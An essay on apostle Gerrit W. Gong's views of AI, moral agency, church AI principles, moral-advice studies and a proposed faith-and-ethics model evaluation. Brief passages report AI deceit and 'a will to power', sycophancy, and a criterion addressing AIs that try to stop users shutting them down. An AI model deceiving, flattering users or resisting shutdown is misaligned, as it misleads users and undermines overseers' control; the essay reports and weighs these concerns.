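# Gerrit W. Gong on human agency, moral choice and artificial intelligence

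## Gong, the doctrine of moral agency and the church's AI principles of 2024

Gerrit W. Gong is an apostle of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the largest of the churches that trace their origins to Joseph Smith, who published the Book of Mormon in 1830. The church is based in Salt Lake City and has nearly 18 million members, according to the church-owned Deseret News (2026). Its apostles form the Quorum of the Twelve, which governs under the First Presidency, made up of the church's president and his counsellors. Gong is the apostle who speaks most often about artificial intelligence. He regards it as a useful tool that cannot make a person's moral choices or replace relationships with God and other people, and he wants humans to be accountable for what it does. His view rests on the Latter-day Saint doctrine of moral agency, which holds that people have a God-given power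 to choose between good and evil and are accountable for how they use it.

Gong came to AI through diplomacy, though he grew up in Silicon Valley and his father wrote a physics textbook with William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor. He earned a doctorate in international relations at Oxford in 1981, according to his biography at Ensign College, and joined the US State Department in 1985. George Shultz, then secretary of state, assigned him to help think through what the information age would mean for diplomacy, as Gong recalled in *Faith, Ethics, and Human Dignity in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an address in Istanbul. From 1989 he directed the Asian studies programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research centre, where he also held the chair in China studies, according to Pacific Forum's *Gerrit Gong*. He has been an apostle since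 31 March 2018, and he co-chairs the committee that oversees the church's working group on AI. His background is in government and policy, and his talks on AI give considerable attention to regulation, concentrated capital and competition between governments.

### Agency, accountability and effort

Latter-day Saint scripture includes the Bible, the Book of Mormon and the Doctrine and Covenants, a collection mostly of revelations to Joseph Smith. The main text on agency is the second chapter of 2 Nephi, in the Book of Mormon, where the prophet Lehi teaches his son Jacob about the fall and redemption. Lehi divides creation into things that act, including human beings, and things that are acted upon. In verses 26 and 27 he explains that redemption has left people knowing good from evil and free "to act for themselves and not to be acted upon", so they can choose eternal life or captivity and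 death. Agency in Lehi's sense therefore requires knowledge of good and evil as well as options to choose from.

In Doctrine and Covenants 101:78, a revelation of 1833, God gives people moral agency so that each may be "accountable for his own sins in the day of judgment". Accountability is here the purpose of agency, not merely a result of it. The neighbouring verses are political, defending constitutional law and condemning the bondage of one person to another. They already offered a model of an outside threat to agency, long before computers, in the master who decides for somebody else.

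The remaining text is about how God answers questions. In 1829 Oliver Cowdery, Smith's scribe, tried to translate part of the Book of Mormon record himself and failed. According to Doctrine and Covenants 9:7-9, he failed because he had taken no thought except to ask. He should have studied the matter out in his mind, reached a view, and only then asked God whether it was right. A burning in the breast would confirm a right answer, and a "stupor of thought" would follow a wrong one. On this account, Cowdery's mistake was to request the finished text instead of first forming a judgment for God to confirm or reject. Latter-day Saints now find the passage relevant to chatbots, which can produce finished text on request.

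These texts contain three premises that Gong relies on in his talks more than he argues for. They are that a person cannot delegate a moral choice, that whoever makes a choice is accountable for it, and that, at least in spiritual matters, the effort of working something out is part of the good a person seeks.

Under the premise about delegation, a person can do whatever a chatbot recommends, but doing so is still that person's choice. Software cannot take over the decision because, in Lehi's division, it is among the things that do not act for themselves. The church has turned this into a rule of style. In November 2025, Gong said the church would try to avoid wording that suggests AI has judgment or moral agency (Deseret News, 2025).

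Latter-day Saint practice complicates this premise. Members take counsel from bishops, the lay leaders of their congregations, and from apostles like Gong, and they do not think that doing so takes away their agency. The usual explanation is that members should pray for their own confirmation of what a leader tells them. But a member could also pray about a chatbot's suggestion. If relying on AI is wrong in a way that relying on church leaders is not, the ban on delegation does not explain why, and Gong needs a further claim about what sort of source AI is.

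AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision, challenge the premise in another way. A person chooses the agent's goal but may never see most of the steps it takes. Gong (2025) said in his Rome address, *Faith, Respect, and Moral Compass in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, that such systems "will require us to rethink what we mean by human agency and human effort".

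Only the premise about effort explains what is lost when a member has a chatbot write her talk for Sunday worship, even if she reads it closely and agrees with every line before delivering it. She has chosen the words and answers for them, which satisfies the first two premises, but she has skipped the study that Cowdery also skipped. Gong reasons this way when he says that AI cannot replace divine inspiration "nor the individual work that invites it". Doctrine and Covenants 9 concerns revelation, however, so the premise gives no reason to index census records by hand. This helps explain how the church can be strict about talks and keen on automation.

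### The family that asked ChatGPT about dogs

Gong gave his first extended public example of AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. He was speaking at a devotional at Brigham Young University (BYU), the church's university in Provo, Utah. In the address, *Our Own Best Story*, Gong (2023) recounted parts of a Saturday morning conversation in which his family had tried out the chatbot. Someone asked it for an imaginary business plan for training dogs to operate nuclear power plants. It invented a company called Nuclear Paws and, on request, wrote a testimonial from a satisfied customer, who had been sceptical at first but whose dog Max now ran the plant safely and efficiently. One relative remarked that some kinds of thought work would soon become much faster and others would become a commodity.

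The family had also asked ChatGPT for a journal entry about a Gong family reunion. It described a lodge and skilled chefs. "Impressive, but not true," Gong told the students, since Gong reunions have neither. The example is a poor test of accuracy, because the family supplied no facts and ChatGPT could comply only by inventing them. It better illustrates what a journal is for. Later in the address, Gong urged students to be deliberate about recording their own faith and feelings for the generations after them, which a machine-written entry would not do even if its details were accurate.

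He grouped ChatGPT with powered flight and the Panama Canal as inventions that connect people and transform their surroundings. He said these inventions do not change what matters most spiritually: a person's identity as a child of God, the belonging that comes through covenants (promises made with God), and each person's use of "God-given agency". The story about the dogs reappeared in an endnote to the Rome address, attached to a sentence about steering between no meaningful regulation of AI and too much regulation. By then he was using the story as an example of keeping a sense of proportion.

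### Bednar's warning

David A. Bednar, a fellow apostle, gave a starker warning at a BYU devotional on 23 January 2024. He told students that AI could help them receive "magnificent blessings" but could also "diminish and suffocate your moral agency" (The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, 2024). His talk, *Consider the Wondrous Works of God*, was about work, and it presented AI as a temptation to avoid it (Bednar, 2024). He noted that the word "work" and its derivatives occur more than 1,100 times in the church's English scriptures. He asked students not to let the "supposed accuracy, speed and ease" of modern tools entice them away from the righteous work through which blessings come, and said that there are no spiritual shortcuts for that work.

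Bednar treats faith in Christ as a principle of action. A person who has it acts, and by acting learns and grows more like God. Church News (2024), a church newspaper, quoted him calling work "a necessity for spiritual progress". He also cited Doctrine and Covenants 58:27-28, where the faithful do good of their own free will because the power is in them as "agents unto themselves". In this argument, a tool that does the work for people takes away their chance to act and grow in this way.

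However, the doctrine holds that nobody can delegate a moral choice, so it is hard to see how software could suffocate the power to make one, as Bednar warns. He probably means that it could suffocate the use of that power. Someone who takes every decision from a chatbot is still responsible for each one, but gets less practice at deciding and may grow worse at it. On this reading, the warning is partly a prediction about habit, and scripture cannot show how large the effect is or who suffers from it.

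Bednar used a better verb that November, when he told young adults in a broadcast from BYU-Idaho that the prestige of science might seduce people into "surrendering our precious moral agency" to a technology that can only "think telestial" (quoted in Deseret News, 2024). The telestial kingdom is the lowest of the three heavens in Latter-day Saint teaching. Surrendering is something a person does, so the verb leaves responsibility with the person, as the doctrine does.

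### The talk of March 2024

On 13 March 2024, seven weeks after Bednar's devotional, Gong addressed church employees around the world together with John C. Pingree, a senior leader who directed the church's Correlation Department. Gong asked them to take a "neither giddy nor alarmist" view of generative AI, according to the church's release on the meeting (The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, 2024). The church saw promise in family history research, in automating routine processes and above all in translation. It also hoped that members could ask questions in ordinary language and get answers drawn from approved church sources.

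An employee who watched the broadcast described the demonstrations in a thread that Book of Mormon Consensus' *AI in the Church* (2024) reposted. Gong talked about how he and his family used ChatGPT, showed what the video generator Sora could do, and played a deepfake of his own voice trained on his talks, which the employee found "freaky accurate". This is one admiring viewer's account, but the deepfake fits the main worry in the official release. Forgers will target church leaders because they have familiar faces and voices, many public recordings and determined opponents.

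Gong recommended relying on the Holy Spirit, wisdom and trusted sources to guard against deepfakes. He told staff to be wary of anything that "does not feel right" or contradicts what they know to be true. Trusted sources seem the most reliable part of this advice, because a good forgery of an apostle's voice feels right, but a listener can check whether the words appear on the church's website.

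The church's release and LDS Living, a magazine for church members, report one sentence from the talk differently. In the release, generative AI "can never replace revelation or generate truth", while LDS Living quotes Gong as saying that it cannot generate "truth from God". The shorter version is false if truth means true statements, because software can produce correct sentences that no one has written before. The longer version is a claim about where divine truth comes from, and Gong repeated it in that form in November 2025.

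Gong cautioned the employees against using AI's speed to flood members with audio and video, and reminded them that the church is not mainly a supplier of information. He said the Holy Ghost must be able to attest to the form as well as the content of everything the church puts out. This standard is stricter than accuracy, since a factually correct message in a cloned voice could fail it. The church has since ruled out cloning its leaders' voices.

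In *The Church on Artificial Intelligence*, the Latter-day Saint transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (2024) took Gong's remark in the talk about bringing body and spirit together "in new ways" as a hint that people who build AI are repeating God's creation of humanity. Gong's 2023 address suggests a plainer reading, because he used similar language there about the union of spirit and body in the resurrection. The church also does not credit software with moral agency, so it is unlikely to regard AI as offspring.

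### The seven principles

The March meeting was held to introduce seven principles for the church's own use of AI. LDS Living reported that the First Presidency and the Quorum of the Twelve had approved all of them. The principles fall into four groups.

| Group | What the church undertakes |
|---|---|
| Spiritual connection | To use AI to "support and not supplant connection between God and His children" |
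| Spiritual connection | To use it in "positive, helpful, and uplifting ways" that keep to the church's honesty, ethics, values and standards |
| Transparency | That people dealing with the church "will understand when they are interfacing with artificial intelligence" |
| Transparency | To attribute AI-made content when its "authenticity, accuracy, or authorship" could mislead or cause misunderstanding |
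| Privacy and security | To "safeguard sacred and personal information" |
| Accountability | To follow church policies and all applicable laws |
| Accountability | To be "measured and deliberate", regularly testing and reviewing outputs for accuracy, truthfulness and compliance |

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints adds a preamble to the principles on its standing page, *Principles for Church Use of Artificial Intelligence*, stating that AI does not replace "divinely appointed sources" but can help people search for and reach them. Under this preamble, a chatbot may lead a reader to a passage of scripture but may not be offered as a substitute for it.

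The seven principles bind the church as an institution and the people who work for it. Pingree said that they were meant to support responsible use "by the Church workforce" and that they "may also be helpful" to members and friends of the church, who are not required to follow them. Gong has said that he also presented them to the general authorities and general officers, the church's senior leaders. In Rome he dated the introduction of the principles to April and May 2024, perhaps with those later presentations in mind. Members received their own guidance in December 2025, in the General Handbook, the church's official policy manual.

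The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *LDS principles for AI* (2024), called the church's AI principles "better than most of what is done in this area". At a summit in Athens in May 2026, leaders of other faiths, including Jeanette Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition, hoped to learn from the principles but doubted that they could reproduce them, Deseret News reported. Evangelical congregations and Jewish communities have no central body that could issue such rules. Doran Katz, an educator at the Jewish institution Tikvah, said that no one could expect that degree of centralization in Judaism.

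Bednar and Gong both emphasize moral agency, but the term appears in none of the seven principles. The closest equivalent is the promise to support and not supplant, which protects a relationship with God but leaves open who decides what. The transparency rules give the church some discretion, because it judges when unlabelled content might mislead. Under accountability, the church promises compliance and testing, but it does not say how often it will test, commit to publishing the results, or name anyone who must answer for a tested system's errors. In the scriptures, accountability belongs to the particular person who made a choice, but an employee could not learn from the principles who that person is.

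## Why Gong says AI cannot give moral or spiritual guidance, July to October 2025

In two addresses in 2025, Gong gave his reasons for thinking a chatbot is a worse counsellor than a bishop, which the doctrine that nobody can delegate a moral choice does not explain. He spoke on 29 July in Istanbul to the world council of Religions for Peace, an interfaith organization. On 21 October he spoke at the Rome Summit on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence, which met at the Collegio Teutonico in Vatican City, according to Church News' *AI needs 'moral grounding and moral compass,' Elder Gong says* (2025).

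In these talks Gong states his beliefs more than he argues for them, and his premises are scattered among remarks on markets and regulation. They form four arguments when put in order.

| Argument from | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Human origin | Humans supply AI's training data and moral principles, and human moral understanding is limited. Even superhuman reasoning is only reasoning, and God is more than that. | AI "is not and cannot be God". |
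| Uncreated intelligence | Intelligence in the theological sense is light and truth, which nobody made or can make. People make AI. | AI does not have intelligence in this sense. |
| Experience | Compassion, judgment and faith require a body, lived experience and real relationships. AI has none of these. | AI cannot speak for people's deepest values or give "independent moral guidance". |
| Relationships | People live in relationships with God, each other, nature and themselves, which rest on covenants. AI cannot make a covenant. | AI cannot take the place of any of these relationships. |

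### Why AI cannot be God

Gong told the Istanbul council that many people talk "too glibly" about "godlike AI". He said that training data comes from humans and that a system's moral principles "are only those its creators consciously inject and align".

The claim about conscious design is wrong for large language models, which also acquire values that nobody chose. Gong's own remarks in Rome count against it. He called AI systems "black boxes" whose moral underpinnings people do not fully understand, and said that they can exhibit deceit and "a will to power", perhaps because of their training data. Presumably no developer intended those traits. This does little to weaken his conclusion, since being unintended does not make a trait any more divine.

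The claim that whatever humans make must share their limits is more doubtful. Gong reminded the council that Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo had beaten human champions at chess, *Jeopardy!* and Go. He could reply that moral understanding is unlike skill at games, but pupils do sometimes become wiser than their teachers. He makes a better argument when he grants that AI may reach superhuman reasoning but adds that God is not "defined solely by reasoning". If so, more reasoning alone cannot turn a machine into God. Believers in many religions could accept this argument, and atheists would accept its conclusion anyway because they don't believe God exists.

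Gong's argument that AI is not God is a reason not to worship it. It does little to show whether a member should ask a chatbot how to make peace with her brother, because Latter-day Saints also ask bishops for advice, and bishops are not God either.

In both addresses, Gong cites *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the Vatican's note on artificial and human intelligence. There the Vatican reaches a similar conclusion by considering the people who would worship AI. Since human minds build AI from human material, people who put it in God's place would be worshipping humanity and enslaving themselves to their own work. This argument does not depend on how capable AI becomes. Gong came close to this argument in Rome with a reading of the Tower of Babel he had learned from Rabbi David Rosen, in which the builders wept more over broken bricks than over dead workers.

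Latter-day Saints also have an unusual view of the difference between God and other beings. In 1844 Joseph Smith taught that a mind can progress until it becomes like God, according to the Joseph Smith Papers' *Intelligence*. Gong therefore cannot simply say, as many Christians would, that nothing below God could become like him. He needs to explain why humans can make that progress and AI cannot, and his theology of intelligence seems to offer a reason.

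### Intelligence that nobody made

Doctrine and Covenants 93, a revelation of May 1833, teaches that intelligence "was not created or made, neither indeed can be" (verse 29) and that the glory of God is intelligence, "or, in other words, light and truth" (verse 36). Gong quoted both verses in Rome and concluded that divine intelligence "is not and cannot be artificial". In November he extended the claim to "divine and human intelligence", as reported in Deseret News' *Church of Jesus Christ won't use AI to create images of Jesus* (2025). The extension fits the Latter-day Saint belief that people existed as eternal intelligences before God organized them as his spirit children.

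Much of Gong's argument depends on what "intelligence" means. *Intelligence, Intelligences*, a study guide entry from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, gives three senses: the light of truth that gives life to all things, the spirit children of God, and the spirit element that existed before they did. Computer scientists use the word differently. John McCarthy, who organized the field's founding workshop in 1956, defined the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. A system could lack everything on the church's list and still meet McCarthy's standard. Gong acknowledges the difference by speaking of intelligence "in its theological sense", so his argument cannot show that AI reasons badly. It can keep a listener from concluding that AI shares in the glory of God because it is intelligent, which may be all he intended.

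The argument also has a gap, even for people who accept the scripture. If nobody can make intelligence, something people make might still hold it. Latter-day Saints believe that an eternal intelligence lives in a child's new body. The Joseph Smith Papers' *Doctrine and Covenants 93* (2020), a historical commentary, explains that the revelation challenged the usual Christian doctrine of creation from nothing and taught that even God cannot create intelligence. In an 1839 sermon, Smith reportedly said that God called the spirits before him and "organized them". On this account, God also works with intelligence he did not make. Gong does not state the further premise he needs, that God will not join a spirit to a computer and that humans cannot, though most members would probably grant it.

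Some Latter-day Saint thinkers have explored this gap. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, which wants to use technology to extend human abilities, published *The redemption of artificial intelligence* in 2015. The essay sets out a model in which personal identity emerges from eternally intelligent matter, without a literal birth of spirits before mortal life. It suggests that, to the extent that God shapes such intelligences, his work resembles the making of AI. This is a minority view, but Latter-day Saint teaching offers it more support than most Christian theology would, because it treats spirit as a form of matter, as *Each Atom an Agent* notes in BYU Studies Quarterly.

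Gong's Catholic hosts could not have accepted the premise that human intelligence is uncreated, because the Vatican regards it as a gift from God, who created humans. A secular reader has no reason to accept the premise either. Both might agree with the Vatican's weaker claim, made without that premise, that AI is a product of human intelligence and not an artificial form of it.

### Bodies and moral judgment

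Gong found more common ground with the Vatican on the body. In Rome he quoted its statement that "the entire human person is simultaneously both material and spiritual" alongside Doctrine and Covenants 88:15, where the spirit and the body together are the soul. In both passages, the body is part of what a person is, but the two churches disagree about what a spirit is. The Vatican holds that the soul transcends the material world, while Latter-day Saints believe that spirit is itself material.

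Gong said in Rome that benevolence, compassion, judgment, optimism and faith "require lived embodied experience" and authentic relationships. The Istanbul version had the same list without the word "embodied". The scripture he added in Rome, Doctrine and Covenants 93:33, does not quite support that word, because its promise that spirit and element joined together receive "a fulness of joy" is about happiness rather than wisdom.

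Doctrine and Covenants 130:22 is harder to reconcile with Gong's argument. It describes the Holy Ghost, to whom Latter-day Saints look for guidance, as a personage of spirit without a body of flesh and bones. If the best moral guide has no such body, the lack of one cannot be what disqualifies AI. Gong could answer that the Holy Ghost is divine and already knows the truth, whereas everyone else has to learn it by living. That is a reasonable reply, but it makes having a body one way to gain moral knowledge rather than a requirement for it.

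The argument that moral guidance requires experience is stronger when it doesn't rely on scripture. The Vatican argues that human understanding grows through the senses, emotions and relationships, and that people learn things from an illness or a reconciliation that no device working only with data can match. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reports that many scholars of ethics hold a similar view, that moral judgment requires exposure to feelings such as joy and suffering.

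However, a language model trains on an enormous written record of other people's joy and suffering. A counsellor who has never been divorced can still advise someone who is divorcing, partly because she has listened to people who have been through it. How far AI can do the same depends on how much of what people learn from experience can be conveyed in writing, and nobody has measured that. The Vatican says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves some room for doubt. Gong became firmer between his two talks, saying in Istanbul that no set of AI algorithms "should determine" people's most treasured values and in Rome that none "can determine" them.

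### What people think of AI's moral advice

Gong cites one study that seems to count against his view. An endnote to the phrase "moral compass" in the Rome address lists *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, which Danica Dillion, Debanjan Mondal, Niket Tandon and colleagues published in Scientific Reports in February 2025. Gong does not discuss its results.

Dillion and colleagues ran two experiments, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, which covered an earlier version of the paper. In one, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by other people and by GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model. The participants rated the model's explanations slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful. In the other, 900 people rated advice that GPT-4o, a later model, and the philosopher Kwame Anthony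 Appiah gave on 50 dilemmas. Appiah writes The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. GPT-4o's advice was rated more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about as nuanced. It also used more moral and positive language, which may explain part of its lead.

Meincke and colleagues noted that GPT-4o's training data might have included some of Appiah's columns. For their own comparison, they used GPT-4 and 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after that model's release, and they gave it one of Appiah's replies as a guide to style. Their raters included business students, people recruited online, and a small panel of academics and clergy. The raters found GPT-4's advice and Appiah's about equally useful. When they had to pick one, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The 11 experts who made this choice picked GPT-4's 55.5% of the time, but they are too few to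 support a firm conclusion.

The researchers then asked 642 people whose advice they preferred. Those who had not yet seen any advice chose AI for 27.4% of the dilemmas. Among people who read both answers, the figure was 46.8% with the sources labelled and 53.7% without labels. The first group was asked whom they would rather consult, while people who read the answers were asked which was more useful, so some of the rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may come from the wording. The question was the same with and without labels, and knowing that the advice came from AI lowered the figure by about seven points.

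These numbers all measure how readers react to advice. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that someone reading quickly may reject an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reported that a researcher named Maier and his team found that AI models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas even more than people do, and had a bias between yes and no answers that people do not show. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that moral answers could shift when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Newer models may be more consistent, but good ratings alone would not show that.

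Gong does not define "independent moral guidance", so it is unclear whether any of this bears on his claim. He had just traced AI's moral principles back to its creators, so he probably means guidance that has some source beyond them. In that case, a model could beat Appiah in every test and still only be passing on what people had taught it. For example, MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from one ethicist's answers, could only approximate what that ethicist would advise, as *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains. Language models also learn from human material, though it comes from far more people, who disagree with each other.

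But Appiah also learned from other people, and nobody considers that a flaw in his column. Dependence on human sources therefore cannot be what makes AI a bad adviser, so Gong has to rely on the argument from experience. The ratings do show that people can find AI's moral advice useful. Gong did not deny this, though some of his listeners in Istanbul may have thought he did. In Rome he dropped the phrase about moral guidance and made a point that no survey of advice columns could refute, warning against the impression that AI can provide "independent spiritual or divine revelation".

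### Thou, They, It and I

Gong's remaining argument is about relationships. In Istanbul he listed four "core relationships" as I, It, They and Thou, and in Rome he reversed the order so that God came first. Thou stands for communion with God, They for community and compassion with other people, It for harmony with nature, and I for clarity about oneself. He connected Thou and They to the two great commandments, to love God and to love one's neighbour. What he calls covenant belonging, which he contrasts with mere contracts, holds the scheme together.

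Gong took the pronouns from Martin Buber, the Jewish philosopher whose *I and Thou* first appeared in German in 1923. For Buber, they mark two ways of relating to anything. A person can meet a neighbour as a Thou, with full attention, or treat the same neighbour as an It, a thing to use or study. Buber thought a person could even meet a tree as a Thou. Gong instead gives each kind of thing a fixed pronoun, so that nature is always It and other people are always They. He thereby loses Buber's contrast, which would have given him a good complaint against companies that treat lonely people as a supply of screen time. Buber's view is also little help in ruling out machines, because if a tree can be a Thou, a chatbot is not excluded just because of what it is.

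Gong says AI cannot give this guidance because it has no covenant relationship with people. AI algorithms "do not love, bless or relate to us by divine covenant", he said in the November remarks that Deseret News reported. In a 2026 video he said that AI can answer questions but "cannot answer prayers", according to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *AI Can Further, Not Replace, Human Relationships, Elder Gong Teaches* (2026). A secular reader will not accept a premise about divine covenants but can reach a similar conclusion by considering ordinary promises. A chatbot can produce the sentence "I will always be here for you", but the software gives up nothing by staying, and the company that runs it can withdraw the product next month.

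This underlies Gong's warning about chatbot companions. "To sit alone with an AI chatbot is really to sit alone," he said in Rome, and he called the experience "soliloquy masquerading as dialogue". In his scheme a chatbot is not God, a neighbour or part of nature, so the user can only be relating to himself. Taken literally, the remark is inaccurate, because chatbot users often learn facts they could not have learned by talking to themselves. It works better as a description of who has something at stake, since the user can be lonely or comforted and, in Gong's view, the chatbot cannot.

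Gong can hardly object to soliloquy itself, since he told students in 2023 to record their own faith and feelings for later generations. He must object to the masquerade, which explains why he also warns against anthropomorphizing AI, or treating it as a person. The Vatican describes the harm in more detail. It worries that children who get used to chatbots will treat human relationships as transactions and see their teachers as dispensers of information. It also accepts that AI can do good where it helps people form real connections. Gong's examples fit that exception, such as the parents he praised for using AI to make cartoons of their children helping neighbours. But his warning depends heavily on whether people who confide in chatbots see less of their friends, and he cites no study of this.

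Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, threatens the relationship that Gong calls "I". Developers train models partly on human ratings, and people often like answers that agree with them. Gong said that memory and personalization could turn AI into an "echo chamber", and that "made-to-order" truth "is not truth". Someone who wants to understand himself clearly needs to hear from people who will contradict him. Doctrine and Covenants 93:24 defines truth as knowledge of things as they are, were and will be, so it does not depend on what the person asking wants, though people can accept this point without the scripture.

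Gong's warning about sycophancy is the easiest of his warnings for a secular reader to share, and the one engineers could most plausibly make obsolete. Better training might reduce sycophancy, but no amount of training would enable a chatbot to make a covenant in Gong's sense. The warning is also another reason to be cautious about advice ratings, since an agreeable adviser may score well. Dillion's raters judged advice on other people's dilemmas, so the models had less opportunity to flatter them than they have with someone who asks about his own marriage.

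### Cannon's case for AI as a spirit child

Lincoln Cannon, the transhumanist who had found hints of a new creation in Gong's 2024 talk, praises the Istanbul address in his October 2025 essay *God, Humanity, and Artificial Intelligence*. He calls it perhaps the most important speech on AI so far by a leader of the church. He agrees with Gong that AI is not God, that worshipping it would be idolatry, that God and humans are more than reasoning, and that a small group should not control AI's values. He then argues from Latter-day Saint scripture that people should raise AI as their "spirit children".

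Cannon's main premise is that agency comes in degrees. In the Book of Moses, another Latter-day Saint scripture, God gives people knowledge when he creates them but gives them agency in Eden. In Doctrine and Covenants 93, Christ "received not of the fulness at the first" and grew from grace to grace. The same section says people can lose light and truth through disobedience. Cannon concludes that AI, which has less agency than humans, might gain moral agency if humans help it. He therefore dislikes Gong's word "tool", although he notes that scripture also calls people instruments in God's hands. He hopes AI will one day join humans as a co-creator.

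These passages describe growth in beings who already have intelligence in the church's sense, and Cannon does not show that software is such a being. He also reads Gong's phrase "moral compass" as if AI already had one, but Gong means the values that should guide a system's responses. Gong wants more than a few technologists to control those values, and Cannon infers from this that the compass would become "agential". But the values would still be under human control if more people shared that control.

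Cannon is right, though, that the scriptures leave more open than Gong does. Gong moves from what AI lacks to what it can never have, but Doctrine and Covenants 93 does not fully support that step. He asserted it in November when he said that AI can "in no fundamental way" enter into covenantal relationships. The disagreement matters for how people should treat AI. Cannon warns that if humans oppress it as a slave, it will come to embody their cruelty. Gong lists people's duties to God, their neighbours, nature and themselves, but mentions none to AI.

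## Who answers for the values built into AI, July 2025 to September 2026

In Istanbul, Gong had claimed that an AI system has only the moral principles its creators consciously give it. By September 2026 he had moved to a broader account that fits language models better. In *AI is not value–neutral*, an article for the magazine Diplomatic Courier, Gong (2026) argued that every AI system reflects choices about which information to include, which sources to trust and how to respond when human values conflict. This applies even to models meant to be neutral, because their developers have to decide what neutral means.

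The newer account covers what developers leave out as well as what they put in. A company may never have discussed how its chatbot should talk to a grieving parent, but the chatbot will still respond in some particular way. Koenig and Rone point out in *From tech wars to tech culture wars?* (2026) that values often get into AI systems unintentionally, and that companies and governments also shape them on purpose.

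Gong does not want companies or governments to settle the values built into AI alone. In Rome he said that profit-driven technology companies should not determine society's "AI moral compass". At the Athens summit seven months later, Gong (2026) added "politically-motivated governments" in *Faith, Moral Compass, and the Gift of Possibility*. His reason is that AI concentrates information, technology and capital, and therefore power, which threatens the independence of people, companies and countries. He still sees a role for companies and called efforts to limit AI's help with catastrophic weapons important. He ended by saying that people will not reach their full potential until "we, and not any technology, take responsibility to chart our best future".

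"We" is a very large group, but whoever trains the model will probably work for one of the companies Gong does not want to leave in charge. His remedy is to have outsiders test the models and publish the results, which would give developers a reason to listen to everyone else.

### The proposal for a faith and ethics evaluation

In Istanbul, Gong appealed to faith communities to help make AI safe, ethical and trustworthy, according to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Elder Gong Calls for Faith Communities to Help Safe, Ethical, Trustworthy AI* (2025). In Rome, he proposed a Faith and Ethics AI Evaluation, a set of tests of how accurately and respectfully models portray religious people and their beliefs. Developers would have time to work with the first results before a public leaderboard compared their models. The evaluators would publish their purposes and findings but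 keep some questions secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass. Gong listed seven criteria and defined them in an endnote.

| Criterion | What it asks of a model |
|---|---|
| Faith-faithful | To reflect a faith's own descriptions and authorized sources, and not to write about living religions in the past tense |
| Accurate and expert | To know the subject at doctoral level, cite sources, explain its reasoning and admit that it can make mistakes |
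| Child-appropriate | To disclose that it is AI, let parents limit content, and follow the doctrine of a family's faith community on request |
| Pluralism-aware | To recognize disagreement within a faith |
| Resistant to deluge | To distinguish what a faith says from what others say about it, even if the others have written far more |
| Human-centred | To support human flourishing and moral agency, show a commitment to preserving life, and have or allow an override if it tries to stop users from shutting it down |
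| Multilingual | To do all of this across world languages |

Moral agency, which the church's seven principles of 2024 do not mention, appears here under the human-centred criterion. The shutdown requirement is the easier half to test, because a tester can try to turn the system off. It hardly matters for an ordinary chatbot, since the user can close the window, but it matters more for an AI agent that keeps working on a company's computers after the employee who started it has gone home. Gong gives the power of shutdown to "user(s)", which could mean that employee, the company or a customer affected by the agent's work.

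Support for moral agency is much harder to test. If someone asks whether to leave her job, a direct answer might help her choose or make the choice for her. Bednar's warning about spiritual shortcuts suggests that a good answer would leave some of the work to her, but Gong does not say what a tester should look for.

### What the consortium measured

The proposal became CEFE-AI, the consortium of researchers from Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities. It presented its first research in Athens on 26 May 2026. Gong gave the keynote address there and advises the consortium, so he has a stake in its work. The idea came from the church, according to DZ Kalman, who interviewed the consortium's academic lead, the BYU computer scientist David Wingate, for Sinai and Synapses. Gong had promised in Rome that the evaluation would be financially independent, but did not say of whom.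 The B. H. Roberts Foundation helped pay for the two studies of model behaviour, and Joshua Coates of the foundation co-wrote both.

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked whether models mention religion when a question is not about religion but religion might help to answer it. They took most of their questions from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and others from faith communities. They surveyed 1,125 American adults about 343 questions. Each person rated ten questions, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), on whether an answer would refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. The researchers kept the 150 questions on which people's expectations and the models' answers differed most.

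The researchers put each question once to 27 models and used another AI model to check the answers for religious content. Any mention of a religion, a religious leader or a practice such as prayer received full credit, and about 8% of answers received it. Depending on the topic, people expected religion to come up 45% to 59% of the time, while models mentioned it 5% to 16% of the time, according to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026).

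The size of that gap means little, because the researchers chose questions where it was large. They had also filtered the WildChat material, keeping only questions they thought a good answer would probably address by mentioning religion. The full pool of 343 provides better evidence. In that pool, people's expectations and the models' behaviour were only weakly correlated (r = 0.257), so models do seem poor at raising religion when people would expect it.

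It is less clear whether people want AI models to raise religion. The survey asked about questions that might come up "between two ordinary people", not between a person and a chatbot, and it asked what people expected rather than what they would find helpful. The average rating was about 3, or "maybe". Walker (2026) wrote in Church News, in *Do AI Models Omit Religion?*, that most people expect religious perspectives in such answers, which is a stronger claim than "maybe". The Wild Hunt's *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions* (2026) added that the respondents were all American and that nobody had tested whether religious content improves the advice.

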